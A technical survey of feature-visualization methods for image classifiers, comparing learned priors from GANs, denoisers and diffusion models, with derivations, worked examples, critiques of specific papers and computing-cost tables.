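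CLIP, which had no part in generating the images, named the correct class for 66.6% of VITAL's images of ResNet50 classes, compared with 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. Because VITAL copies statistics from photographs of the class, one would expect a high rate whether or not ResNet50 uses everything in the picture.

The comparison with MACO also depends on settings. When MACO optimized images for ResNet50, the network assigned only 29% of them to the intended class. In tests by Fel and colleagues, six other classifiers recognized 82% to 97% of the images MACO made for a related network, ResNetV2. The two studies used different image sizes, 224 and 512 pixels across, which may explain part of the gap. Both studies also showed their images to people, whose answers are better evidence about interpretability than any classifier's.

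### Searching the codes of a trained generator

Years before MACO and VITAL, other researchers had dealt with global structure by letting a network learn it. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, introduced DGN-AM (deep generator network activation maximization). It places a trained generator G in front of the network under study and searches for a code y instead of an image:

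y* = arg max [s(G(y)) − λ·‖y‖], with λ = 0.005.

Both networks stay frozen. At each step, the gradient of the activation passes back through the network under study to the pixels, and then through the generator to the code.

The code consists of 4,096 numbers, the activations of the sixth layer of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. The generator learned to reconstruct photographs from these activations. It was trained to match each photograph's pixels and CaffeNet activations, and to fool a discriminator, as in a GAN. In DGN-AM, a generator that inverted an earlier, convolutional layer worked worse and again produced repeated fragments. Each number in a convolutional layer's code controls one small area, so the search has to coordinate many numbers, none of which determines whether the picture contains one robin or four, whereas a number in the sixth layer can affect the entire picture.

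The prior in DGN-AM is the generator's range, the set of all images it can produce. A colour image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 values, and the range is a surface of at most 4,096 dimensions within that space. The static that fools a classifier lies mostly outside this surface, so the search can't reach it. But Nguyen and colleagues describe their generator as close to a true generative model but not quite one, because it has neither a natural sampling procedure nor an implicit density over images. An ordinary photograph and a bizarre picture therefore count as equally plausible if the generator can produce both from codes with the same norm.

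The length penalty and clipping are two rough rules that keep the codes reasonable. Clipping limits each number in the code to between zero and three standard deviations, measured on real photographs, and it improved the images substantially. Neither rule defines a density over images. Even if the codes had a known density, the density of an image would also depend on how much G stretches the code space at that point.

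A prior that only limits which images can be generated has different consequences from one that assigns images a probability density. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image synthesized for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. This inference fails with an accurate density over photographs, because mowers usually stand on grass and the prior would add it whether or not the unit responds to it. In DGN-AM, grass appears because it raises the activation, because the generator can't easily draw a mower without it, or because the search happened to leave it there. The inference is therefore stronger than it would be with a density, but it can still be wrong.

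The generator also cannot show anything outside its range. DGN-AM draws human and animal faces badly, so its image for a face-selective unit will be poor even if the unit detects faces well. Image quality was also lower for GoogLeNet than for CaffeNet, and lower still for ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator may be better suited to CaffeNet's features, or that gradients may pass less well through deeper networks. If the generator is the cause, a difference between two networks' images may only reflect how similar each network is to CaffeNet.

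They also chose the penalty, step size and number of steps by eye, trying random settings and keeping those that gave the best-looking images. They did this because they had found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognizable its image was. To check that the images reflect the units as well as the prior, they retrained networks on altered photographs. Other researchers have since compared this generator with BigGAN, a later GAN, on the same units.

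### Plug and Play Generative Networks

DGN-AM has another fault, which is that its images for one unit all look alike. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it kept returning a close-up of one plant against a green background. These images resembled the nine photographs that excited the unit most and missed the variety of the class. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, responded by replacing the rough rules with a learned prior and the optimizer with an approximate sampler. The sampler is their three-term update from the discussion of regularizers above, with a network R supplying the first term:

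x ← x + ε₁·[R(x) − x] + ε₂·∂log p(y|x)/∂x + noise.

Here ε₁ weights the prior, ε₂ weights the condition (a chosen class or unit y), and ε₃ is the standard deviation of the noise.

R is a denoising autoencoder, and the prior term works because denoising reveals the slope of the log density. Let x̃ be an image x plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Training on squared error makes the best possible R output the average of all clean images that could have produced x̃, weighted by their probability. The density of noisy images is

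p_σ(x̃) = ∫ p(x)·N(x̃; x, σ²I) dx,

where N is the Gaussian density of the noise. The gradient of N with respect to x̃ is N·(x − x̃)/σ². Differentiating under the integral and dividing by p_σ(x̃) therefore gives

∂log p_σ(x̃)/∂x̃ = [R(x̃) − x̃]/σ².

R's correction equals σ² times the score function of the noisy images, and that score function approaches the score function of clean images as σ shrinks. For example, if an image is a single number drawn from N(0, 1), σ = 0.5 and the noisy value is 2, the best guess for the clean value is 2/1.25 = 1.6, so the correction is −0.4. Dividing by σ² = 0.25 gives −1.6, which is the slope at 2 of the log density of the noisy values, N(0, 1.25). The slope for clean images at 2 is −2.

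Applying the update to pixels made the images blurrier over time and changed them only slightly in hundreds of steps. Nguyen and colleagues therefore applied it to DGN-AM's codes, with a denoising autoencoder for codes as the prior. The search moved faster, but the images were no better than DGN-AM's. The best version replaced the autoencoder with the generator and CaffeNet-style encoder together. This pair turns a code into an image and the image back into a code, which tends to make an implausible code more plausible.

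The settings were far from those needed for exact sampling. For the separate code autoencoder, with σ = 1, they used ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻⁵. This weights the condition, relative to the prior, 100,000 times as heavily as Bayes's rule would. A correct sampler with a step of 10⁻⁵ would also need noise of √(2 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 0.0045, about 450 times what they added. Their best version used noise of only 10⁻¹⁷, and more noise often made the images worse.

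DGN-AM, run with the same tiny amount of noise and no learned prior, kept producing the same image, whereas the new version moved from one planetarium to another. Most of the added variety therefore can't have come from the noise. The new version's output shows several things that excite a unit, but the method gives no reason to trust how often each one appears.

Variety mattered most for a unit inside AlexNet that earlier work had labelled a face detector. The new method produced human faces from several angles, dog faces and masks, but also houses whose windows resemble eyes. A researcher who had seen only one optimized face would have had no reason to suspect that houses also activate the unit. The generated images were still much less varied than photographs. By a standard measure of image similarity, 829 of the 1,000 generated classes were more varied than the least varied class of real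 photographs, compared with 999 of the real classes.

The same three terms reappear in diffusion guidance. Taking the logarithm of the tilted distribution and differentiating removes the constant Z(β) and leaves

∂log q_β(x)/∂x = ∂log p(x)/∂x + β·∂s(x)/∂x.

If s(x) is log p(y|x), this is the sum of the prior and condition terms, and β is the ratio of their weights. Guidance adds the gradient of the activation to a diffusion model's learned score function. Plug and Play Generative Networks use a denoiser for one noise level. The main advance of diffusion models is that they use many levels, which lets them determine the layout of the picture before the detail.

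### How the priors compare

For interpretability, the most serious failure of a GAN is missing modes, which are kinds of photograph that the generator doesn't produce from any latent code. If a unit responds to one of these kinds, a search through the latent space can't find an example of it, and the results give no sign that anything is missing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that requiring their generator to reconstruct real photographs helps prevent missing modes.

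Training on reconstruction error alone produces blurry images because, when several sharp images fit the same code, their average has the smallest squared error. Removing the adversarial part of the training made the generator's images blurrier, and variational autoencoders commonly produce blurry images too. In principle, flows avoid missing modes because every image has a code.

| Prior | Images it can represent | Can density be evaluated? | Known failures | What must be optimized |
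|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel and total variation penalties | Any, favouring muted and smooth ones | Up to a constant | Repeated fragments, lost detail | Pixels |
| Blur and jitter | Any, favouring those that survive the operation | No | Repeated fragments, noise in deep networks | Pixels |
| Patch statistics | Any, favouring realistic patches | For single patches, in some versions | Incoherent whole | Pixels |
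| MACO | Those with average Fourier magnitudes | No | Repeated patterns | Phases |
| VITAL | Any, favouring activations like the references' | No | Complex layouts, dependence on references | Pixels |
| DGN-AM | The generator's range | No | Little variety, poor faces, weaker on other architectures | Code of 4,096 numbers |
| Plug and Play Generative Networks | The generator's range, favouring plausible codes | No, only an approximate gradient | Less variety than photographs, inexact sampling | Code, by repeated updates |
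| Other GANs | The generator's range | No | Missing modes | Code |
| Variational autoencoder | The decoder's range, plus pixel noise | Lower bound | Blur | Code |
| Normalizing flow | Any of a fixed size | Exactly | Cost of a code as large as the image | Code or pixels |
| Diffusion model | Any, in principle | Bound, or an estimate at extra cost | Many network evaluations per image | Nothing separately, if the activation's gradient steers the denoising |

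## How a diffusion model is used as the prior

Researchers have used four methods to make a diffusion model generate images based on a unit's activation. They push each denoising step towards higher activation, search for a starting noise that leads to high activation, search for a text prompt that does the same, or train the model to generate images from a network's activations.

### Noising, denoising and the score function

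Training begins by adding noise to photographs. At noise level i, a photograph x₀ becomes

xᵢ = √aᵢ·x₀ + √(1 − aᵢ)·ε,

where ε is static with an independent standard normal value for every pixel, and aᵢ falls from almost 1 at the first level to almost 0 at the last level, N. The network sees the noisy image and its level, and learns to predict ε with the smallest squared error. Subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling gives a predicted clean image, x̂₀.

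Because the denoiser is trained on squared error, the best possible x̂₀ is a weighted average of the clean photographs that could have produced xᵢ. Suppose a photograph is a single number, either −1 or +1 with equal probability. The average is tanh(√aᵢ·xᵢ/(1 − aᵢ)). When aᵢ = 0.01, a noisy value of 1 gives a prediction of 0.10, almost midway between the two possible values. When aᵢ = 0.5, a noisy value of 0.5 gives 0.61. When aᵢ = 0.99, almost every noisy value gives a prediction very close to −1 or +1. With real photographs, the predictions start as blurred mixtures of many pictures and are sharp by the end.

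Tweedie's formula connects this average to the score function:

E[x₀ | xᵢ] = [xᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)·∂log pᵢ(xᵢ)/∂xᵢ] / √aᵢ,

where pᵢ is the density of photographs noised to level i. This is the identity behind Plug and Play Generative Networks with a change of scale, since dividing xᵢ by √aᵢ gives the photograph plus noise of variance (1 − aᵢ)/aᵢ. A network that predicts the clean image at every level therefore also supplies the score function at every level.

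### Guiding each denoising step

EnergyDPS, the sampler that Zhou and colleagues propose, adapts diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a method for reconstructing images from incomplete measurements. It uses an existing diffusion model and needs no further training. The algorithm first draws pure static, x_N, and then repeats five steps at each level from N down to 1:

1. Compute the score function û at the current image xᵢ with the diffusion model.
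2. Predict the clean image with Tweedie's formula: x̂₀ = [xᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)·û] / √aᵢ.
3. Draw fresh static, z.
4. Take an ordinary denoising step: x′ = [√rᵢ·(1 − aᵢ₋₁)/(1 − aᵢ)]·xᵢ + [√aᵢ₋₁·(1 − rᵢ)/(1 − aᵢ)]·x̂₀ + σᵢ·z, where rᵢ = aᵢ/aᵢ₋₁.
5. Push the result towards higher activation: xᵢ₋₁ = x′ + ζᵢ·β·∂s(x̂₀)/∂xᵢ.

Step 4 mixes the noisy image with the predicted clean one and adds a little noise of size σᵢ. At the last level a₀ = 1, so the noisy image has weight zero and the predicted clean image has weight one. Without step 5, the loop would produce an ordinary sample from the prior. The guidance strength β and the step size ζᵢ control the strength of step 5.

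Step 5 measures the activation at x̂₀ because the network under study learned from clean photographs, and its response to an image full of static means little. But it takes the gradient with respect to the noisy image, so the calculation runs back through the network under study and then through the diffusion model. For an ideal denoiser, Tweedie's formula gives the effect of the second part exactly:

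∂s(x̂₀)/∂xᵢ = [√aᵢ/(1 − aᵢ)]·Cov(x₀ | xᵢ)·∇s(x̂₀).

Here ∇s is the pixel gradient that ordinary activation maximization follows, and Cov(x₀ | xᵢ) is the covariance of the clean photographs that xᵢ could have come from. The diffusion model thus filters the unit's gradient. If photographs never vary in some direction, such as a particular pattern of faint static, the covariance in that direction is zero and that part of the gradient is removed, even if the pattern would strongly activate the unit.

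The same filter also adds features that the unit doesn't respond to. In the example of correlated birds and branches, the bird unit's gradient is (1, 0), but if the two still have a correlation of 0.8 among the possible clean photographs, the filtered push is proportional to (1, 0.8), which adds branches as well as birds. The co-occurrence problem of the tilted distribution therefore arises within a single step.

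Any differentiable activation can be used, including the predicted response of a brain region. For features of DINOv3, a vision network, Zhou and colleagues reduced a 16 by 16 map of activations to one number by adding 0.3 times the maximum to 0.7 times the average over all positions, with negative values counted as zero. They report that this was more stable than the maximum alone and helped suppress repetitive textures. However, the formula seems to favour repetition, since a pattern with activation 10 at one position and zero elsewhere scores 3.03, while the same pattern at all 256 positions scores 10. If the formula does suppress repetition in practice, the cause must be the optimization or the prior.

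They also switched the guidance off at any step where the activation exceeded a cap. This amounts to replacing s(x) with the smaller of s(x) and the cap, so the target is no longer the tilted distribution. All images above the cap get the same extra weight, and as β grows the target approaches the prior restricted to those images, which is the truncated distribution that the same paper argues against.

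### Whether guidance samples the tilted distribution

To sample the tilted distribution exactly, a sampler needs its score function at every noise level. The density of the tilted distribution after noising is

pᵢ(xᵢ)·E[exp(β·s(x₀)) | xᵢ] / Z(β),

so the exact guidance term is the gradient of log E[exp(β·s(x₀)) | xᵢ]. This requires the activation of every clean image that xᵢ might become. EnergyDPS uses β·s(x̂₀) instead, which is the activation of their average. If the clean images follow a Gaussian distribution and the activation is linear, the two gradients are the same. In general they differ.

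In a simple example, every photograph equals −1 or +1, and s(x) = x². Both values have activation 1, so the true mean activation is 1 at every noise level. But if the noisy value is 0, the predicted clean value is also 0, and so is its activation. Tilting should change nothing because the two values excite the unit equally, so the exact guidance term is always zero. EnergyDPS still pushes the sample, with a gradient of 1.08 in step 5 when aᵢ = 0.5 and the noisy value is 0.5.

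When −1 and +1 are equally likely, this push is harmless because it speeds up the choice between them without favouring either. Suppose instead that 80% of photographs are +1 and 20% are −1. Early predictions are then near the overall average of 0.6, and the gradient of x̂₀² points towards +1. With small steps of the correct size, the share of +1 rises by about 0.128·β when β is small, so β = 0.1 lowers the share of −1 from 20% to about 18.7%. If a unit responds equally to faces, which are common, and to houses with eye-like windows, which are rare, the same bias would make the houses even rarer, and a researcher might miss them.

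A unit that responds to blur would cause the opposite problem. Early predictions are blurred regardless of the final image, so the unit would appear active before the image has any recognizable content.

Zhou and colleagues prove that reversing the noising process with the exact guidance term returns the tilted distribution. The proof assumes that the amount of noise added depends only on the noise level, that the densities at all levels are smooth and positive, that Z(β) is finite, and that sampling starts from the fully noised tilted distribution. In the body of the paper, they describe EnergyDPS as provably faithful under mild conditions. In the appendix, they call the theorem an ideal statement, note that the exact term is generally intractable, and present EnergyDPS as an approximation that trades exactness for generality. The appendix gives no bound on the approximation error.

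As an alternative, the appendix describes training a second network to predict the exact term. The training would have to be repeated for every unit and every β, which is impractical for thousands of sparse autoencoder features.

The step sizes ζᵢ also matter. Adding a term to the score function changes the denoising step by (1 − rᵢ)/√rᵢ times that term, so ζᵢ should equal this factor. In a common noise schedule, where 1 − rᵢ runs from 0.02 at the noisiest level to 0.0001 at the cleanest, the factor shrinks about 200-fold during sampling. A constant ζ would give the late steps far too much weight relative to the early ones. Zhou and colleagues set a guidance learning rate of 0.1, otherwise keep the DPS settings, and tune each method until it reaches a comparable activation. Their final β shouldn't be read as the β of the tilted distribution.

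In a four-cluster test where the score function could be computed exactly, EnergyDPS stayed closer to the prior than retrieval and optimization did at the same mean activation. A stricter test could have compared EnergyDPS's KL divergence from the prior with the smallest possible at that mean activation. By the identity behind the tilted distribution, the difference directly measures EnergyDPS's error, whereas the comparison with retrieval and optimization shows only that its error is smaller than theirs.

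In *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, an independent study, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined DPS on ImageNet photographs and found that its guidance term differs substantially from that of a properly trained conditional model. DPS produced high-quality images, but they varied much less than they should have. Xu and colleagues conclude that DPS is closer to maximizing the posterior density than to sampling from it. If this carries over to EnergyDPS, the case for sampling over optimization is weaker, because the samples would understate how varied the exciting images are. It may not carry over fully, because the study concerned image reconstruction, where a measurement constrains the image much more than a unit's activation does.

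Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove a more general limit in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*. They assume, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. It follows that in some cases every algorithm for posterior sampling takes more than polynomial time, even though sampling from the prior is fast. For example, each image might display a number and the output of such a function for that number. An image is easy to generate by picking a number and computing the output, but generating one with a given output requires inverting the function. Posterior sampling is a special case of tilting, with s(x) equal to the log probability of the measurement given x and β = 1, so no efficient method can sample every tilted distribution.

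This worst-case result rules out a general proof that a fast method like EnergyDPS is accurate, but it doesn't show that units in trained networks are hard cases. Sampling from the prior and keeping only highly activating images avoids the approximation but can be slow. The toy unit with a mean activation of 5 needed about 1.3 million draws per accepted image, which would take two months at four seconds a draw.

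### Searching for a starting noise and conditioning

Instead of correcting the steps, a researcher can leave the sampler alone and change what goes into it. In 2024, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, in *DiG-IN*, did this with Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model. Such a model denoises a compressed code z, and a decoder D turns the finished code into pixels. Their sampler adds no fresh noise along the way:

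zᵢ₋₁ = √aᵢ₋₁·ẑ₀ + √(1 − aᵢ₋₁)·ε̂,

where ε̂ is the predicted noise and ẑ₀ is the predicted clean code. The whole process is therefore a fixed function of its inputs, and gradient ascent can adjust those inputs to raise the activation of the finished image:

max s(D(z₀(z_N, C₁…C_N, ∅₁…∅_N))).

The first input, z_N, is the starting noise. The vectors Cᵢ represent a text prompt and the vectors ∅ᵢ represent an empty one. At each step the model predicts the noise once with each set of vectors and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, which strengthens the effect of the prompt. Normally every step uses the same two sets, but DiG-IN optimizes a separate pair for each step. The gradient must pass back through the decoder and all the denoising steps. Storing all the intermediate results would exceed a graphics processor's memory, so the method recomputes them as needed.

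Unlike EnergyDPS, DiG-IN measures the activation on the finished image, so it avoids treating the activation on an average image as the average activation across images. However, it optimizes an objective instead of sampling. Its objective for a neuron has no term for the probability of the starting noise and doesn't keep that noise in the typical set, so the prior only restricts the result to images the pipeline can produce.

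This constraint is looser than it sounds. With many small steps, a noise-free diffusion sampler behaves like a normalizing flow, in which every code has its own starting noise. In principle, the search can therefore reach even a code for an unrecognizable image, and it has far more numbers to adjust than the 4,096 of DGN-AM. The images probably stay realistic because the search starts from a realistic image and stays close to it, and because the decoder and the denoising steps shape the gradient. The choice of starting point therefore matters a great deal.

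For a neuron, Augustin and colleagues use real photographs to choose the prompt that starts the search. A vision-language model lists the objects in the training images that activate the neuron most. Stable Diffusion then generates pictures of each object, and the search starts from the prompt whose pictures have the highest mean activation. This keeps the search focused, but an explanation presented as generated then depends on dataset search and on the vision-language model's description of the photographs. If that model lists a bird but omits the branch, the search starts with birds even if the neuron responds to branches.

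The same method can start from a particular photograph. Augustin and colleagues first recover noise and vectors that reproduce the photograph, then raise or lower the neuron's activation while penalizing changes to the main object:

d(z) = w₁·‖S_z ⊙ (z − z_photo)‖² + w₂·‖S_x ⊙ (D(z) − x_photo)‖².

The masks S_z and S_x are close to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies position by position. The object stays nearly the same while the background can change, so a researcher can see whether altering the sand around a crab changes the activation. This helps separate the effects of things that usually occur together, but the separation depends on the quality of the mask, and the diffusion model still determines which parts of the background change together.

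### Searching for a prompt

A more restrictive option is to optimize only the text. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, treat some of the words in a prompt as adjustable vectors and leave both the text encoder and the diffusion model frozen. With G as the complete image generator, they look for the prompt

t* = arg max E_z[s(G(z, t))],

where z is the starting noise. Each optimization step uses a newly drawn z. With a single fixed z, the vectors would adapt to that particular noise and lose the ability to produce other images. The result is a prompt that defines a whole distribution, from which a researcher can draw as many images as needed.

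Backpropagating through hundreds of denoising steps would be very slow, so Pennisi and colleagues use a latent consistency model, which needs fewer than ten. They can also fix part of the prompt, for example starting it with "the shape of" to direct the search towards shapes that excite the unit. In their search for spurious features, they maximize both the unit's activation and the probability of a class, so the picture may show features that raise the class probability instead of features the unit responds to.

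The optimized vectors are called a soft prompt, and they need not correspond to any words. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses real words so that people can read the prompt as well as look at the images. It starts from a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a … with … and …", and uses BERT, a frozen language model, to fill them in. It trains only one vector of 768 numbers, placed in front of the sentence, which changes the words BERT chooses.

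Picking a word is a discrete choice, so it has no gradient. DEXTER therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax, which picks one word at random according to BERT's probabilities but passes back a gradient as if the choice were continuous. A table then maps the word from BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 entries to the 49,408-entry vocabulary of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Words without a counterpart become zeros, which steers the search away from them. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the prompt in four steps, and the classifier's activation on that image guides the next update of the search.

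The classifier's gradient is often too weak to be useful by the time it reaches the trained vector. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore record the average result for each word tried in each blank, and add a loss that makes BERT more likely to repeat the best one. For prompts with several blanks, this loss raised the share of images that the classifier assigned to the target class from about 12% to about 75%. So the method works largely by trying words and recording which ones did well, rather than by following the unit's gradient.

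The method also has more than one prior. Stable Diffusion determines what a "harbour" looks like, BERT influences which words are tried, and the fixed sentence favours nouns. A unit that responds to a diagonal boundary between two textures is unlikely to be described accurately in this form.

### What a prompt can't express

Zhou and colleagues turn this limitation into an inequality. Let Q be the set of distributions that some prompt can produce, and let q_β be the tilted distribution with mean activation m. If both minima run over the members of Q whose mean activation is at least m, then

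min KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q_β‖p) + min KL(q‖q_β).

It follows from the identity used to derive the tilted distribution. The best prompt's distance from the prior must be at least the sum of two distances: the tilted distribution's distance from the prior, and the distance between the tilted distribution and the nearest suitable prompt.

A small example shows when the extra term matters. Suppose two independent standard normal numbers, x₁ and x₂, describe an image, and a prompt can shift only the mean of x₁. If the unit's activation is x₁, reaching a mean activation of 5 takes a KL divergence of 12.5 nats with or without the restriction. If the activation is (x₁ + x₂)/√2, the tilted distribution still has a KL divergence of 12.5 nats, but a prompt has to shift the mean of x₁ by 7.07, which takes 25 nats. If the activation is x₂, no prompt can raise its mean to 5.

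When an output class has a name, little is lost by using that name as the prompt. The word "goldfish" produces photographs of goldfish, which excite a "goldfish" output. But features inside a network may respond to a curve, a mesh or a texture in a certain arrangement, for which there may be no word. Augustin and colleagues similarly argue that if nobody knows what activates a neuron, finding the right prompt is as hard as finding out what activates it.

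The inequality holds for any restricted set of distributions, including those a GAN can produce or those EnergyDPS samples, and it doesn't give the size of the gap for real prompts. Soft prompts can express more than words can. On one DINOv3 feature that Zhou and colleagues tested, DEXTER reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods, including DiffExplainer's soft prompts, reached about 15. The limit on words was severe in that case, at least in their implementation.

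The inequality also does not directly compare the methods as people use them, because it assumes they share a prior. In the experiments, DiffExplainer used Stable Diffusion, which was trained on captioned images, while EnergyDPS used a model trained on ImageNet without captions. A difference between their images could come from the prompt restriction or from the different priors.

Restricting prompts to readable text also has an advantage, because a few words can't encode a faint pattern of static tuned to one classifier. If a readable prompt reliably excites a unit, the cause is likely to be something the words describe or something the diffusion model regularly generates alongside it. A researcher can then change one word and check how the unit's response changes.

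### Generating images from a feature map

The remaining approach starts from the activations of a real image and generates pictures that could have produced them. Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, train a diffusion model to do this. They run a photograph through the network under study and take the activations at every position of a layer, which together are called a feature map. For the last convolutional block of ResNet50, the feature map is a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 values at each position. They enlarge the grid to 32 by 32, and a small convolutional network converts it into a form that the diffusion model can use.

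The diffusion model stays frozen. In a design known as ControlNet, a trainable copy of some of its blocks receives the feature map and adds its output to that of the original blocks. The weights connecting the copy to the frozen model start at zero, so the image generator is unchanged at first and gradually comes to depend on the feature map during training. The copy is trained with the usual objective of predicting noise, and the text prompt is always the same generic request for a high-quality image.

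A perfect version of this decoder would sample from p(x | h), the distribution of natural images with feature map h. Whatever h determines would be the same in every sample, and the prior would fill in the rest. If a network discards colour, for example, the samples should vary in colour as much as photographs with that content do. The features therefore don't determine details that vary between samples, but details that stay the same may come from the prior rather than the features.

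Real decoders also make errors. Neukirch and colleagues reconstructed 10,000 ImageNet photographs from each network's features and checked whether the network's top prediction stayed the same. It did for 63% of the images with ResNet50, and for 76% and 81% with the newer networks ConvNeXt and SwinV2. When they averaged the feature map over all positions before giving it to the decoder, the figures fell to between 18% and 23%. They take this to mean that averaged features are too coarse for reliable reconstruction.

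However, these classifiers compute their predictions from the averaged features. An image with the same averaged features would get the same prediction, apart from small effects of resizing, even if its layout were completely different. The missing 77% to 82% must therefore come mostly from the decoder's failure to use the information it had, rather than from information that averaging removed. In those images, the prior has replaced part of what the network encoded instead of only filling gaps.

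Another result suggests the same thing. ResNet50 recognized its original top prediction in 77% of the images generated from SwinV2's features, but in only 63% of those generated from its own. Neukirch and colleagues attribute the poorer colour and texture match of ResNet50's reconstructions mainly to the nature of its features. That may be right, but the same difference would appear if the decoder were worse at extracting information from ResNet50's features.

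FeatInv doesn't maximize any activation, so to explain a unit, Neukirch and colleagues split the feature map into parts that represent different concepts and reduce one part to 25% of its strength. They generate images from the original and altered maps with the same random seeds, measure the colour difference at each pixel, and take the median over five pairs. The result shows where the image depends on the concept. Weakening a concept worked better than strengthening it, perhaps because stronger features lie outside the decoder's training data. A weakened map may also match no natural image, in which case the decoder can only produce an approximation.

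### Computing cost

Zhou and colleagues timed four methods on a single H100 graphics processor, and the papers on DEXTER and FeatInv give their own figures.

| Method | What changes | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset search | Nothing | 4,252 s per image | 3.8 GiB |
| MACO | Fourier phases | 48 s per image | 7.6 GiB |
| EnergyDPS | Each denoising step | 96 s per image | 14.2 GiB |
| DiffExplainer | Soft prompt | 217 s per image | 25.9 GiB |
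| DEXTER | Vector that selects words | About 10 min per class on three H100s, then about 15 s for 100 images and a written report | – |
| FeatInv | Weights of a decoder | 45–60 h of training on two L40s, then about 4 s per image on one | – |

The time given for dataset search is misleading because it attributes a full pass through ImageNet to a single unit. One pass can record the activations of every feature in a layer, so with 10,000 features, the search takes less than half a second per feature.

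Comparing time per image also puts the prompt methods at a disadvantage, because most of DiffExplainer's 217 seconds presumably goes into finding the prompt, and further images then take little time. EnergyDPS has to repeat its whole procedure for every image, so it would be slower than DiffExplainer for a set of just three. Generating four EnergyDPS images for each of 10,000 features would take about 44 days on one processor. FeatInv is fast once trained, but it needs a new decoder for each network and even for each layer.

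## Measurements of how well generative models capture natural images

Using a diffusion model as the prior only makes sense if the model resembles the natural image distribution. It can do this by generating samples that look like photographs, assigning each image the right density p(x), or producing every kind of photograph in the right proportion (coverage).

A model can do well on one of these measurements and badly on another. A program that stores 100 photographs and returns one at random has perfect samples but almost no coverage. If a model with a perfect density is mixed with static so that 99% of its samples are static, its density at any photograph falls at most a hundredfold, a loss of 4.6 nats. For a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, that is 0.0016 bits per pixel, and published comparisons usually report only two decimal places. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski,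 Heinonen and Garg, 2024) credits Theis and colleagues with observing in 2016 that likelihood does not track image quality.

The Fréchet inception distance, the usual measure of samples, compares the mean and covariance of a network's activations on generated images with those on real images. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) points out that this distance doesn't determine how log probabilities are distributed across a set of images.

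### When diffusion models copy their training images

The denoiser with the lowest possible training loss would be correct if the training photographs were the only images that existed. Sampling with it returns one of those photographs, so a useful diffusion model must depart from this optimum in a way that lets it generate new natural images.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, tested how many training images a denoising network needs before it stops copying them. They drew pairs of non-overlapping sets of 1 to 100,000 celebrity portraits, trained one denoiser on each set, and generated images from both denoisers starting from the same noise. With 1 to 100 portraits, each network reproduced a portrait from its own set almost exactly. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled training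 portraits but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that no longer resembled images in either set, and they denoised new portraits as well as the ones they had trained on.

The learned distribution had therefore stopped depending on which portraits were in the set. That doesn't make it the right distribution, because the two networks had the same architecture and could share a mistake. Kadkhodaie and colleagues give a bound on the error:

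KL(p‖p_θ) ≤ ∫ [MSE_θ(σ) − MSE*(σ)]·σ⁻³ dσ,

where p_θ is the model's distribution, MSE_θ(σ) is its mean squared denoising error when the noise has standard deviation σ, and MSE*(σ) is the lowest error that any denoiser could reach. Nobody knows MSE* for photographs, so the bound can't be evaluated where it would be most useful.

Researchers also tested denoising networks on artificial images for which they could approximate the best denoiser. On images with smooth regions separated by smooth contours, the networks performed almost as well as the best denoiser. On images that vary in only a few ways, they kept some noise that the best denoiser would remove, as ripples that follow contours and fill uniform areas. Such ripples could also appear in images guided by a unit's gradient, whether or not the unit responds to them, because the denoiser filters that gradient and may let them through.

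Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, offers an explanation of why trained networks don't simply copy their training images. The simplest case has two training "images", the numbers −1 and +1. At low noise, the exact score function switches abruptly at zero from pulling towards −1 to pulling towards +1. A small network trained with a penalty on large weights learns a smoother function that pulls less strongly in the middle. Suppose the smoothing begins when the noise has standard deviation 0.5, and then affects noisy values between −0.5 and 0.5. In Chen's solution, denoising spreads those values over the whole interval from −1 to +1 and moves all the others exactly onto a training point. About 16% of the samples are therefore new, and 84% are copies.

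Most of the mathematics covers one-dimensional cases like this one, but it shows how new images arise in this account. The training images are fixed points, and the smoothness of the network determines what the model produces between them. This interpolation is a good guess if real photographs also lie between the training images, but otherwise the model produces images unlike any real photograph.

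### How widely log probabilities vary

An ordinary diffusion model learns the score function, and recovering log p(x) from it is slow. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to output −log p directly for a noisy image and its noise variance t. The network's derivative with respect to the image is trained to match the score function, as in ordinary diffusion training, and its derivative with respect to t is trained to match the rate at which the density spreads as noise increases.

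Their test on data with a known density, drawn from two Gaussians with different spreads in 1,000 dimensions, shows why the second condition is needed. A network trained only on the score function at one noise level learned an accurate gradient near the data but the wrong density for one Gaussian relative to the other, because no data lay between them. Plug and Play Generative Networks, which use a denoiser for one noise level, can have the same error. Such a denoiser can have the right gradient near faces and near houses without determining how common faces are relative to houses.

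With both conditions, two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 ImageNet photographs gave almost the same log probability to each image. The networks needed the most data to agree on the images with the highest densities. Guth and colleagues warn, as with the generated faces, that agreement rules out dependence on the training set, but the networks could still share a bias. The average log likelihood was comparable to that of the best published models. Learning a density did not make the network a worse denoiser, except at the lowest noise levels. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) extends the method to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, and reports that the extra condition improves denoising.

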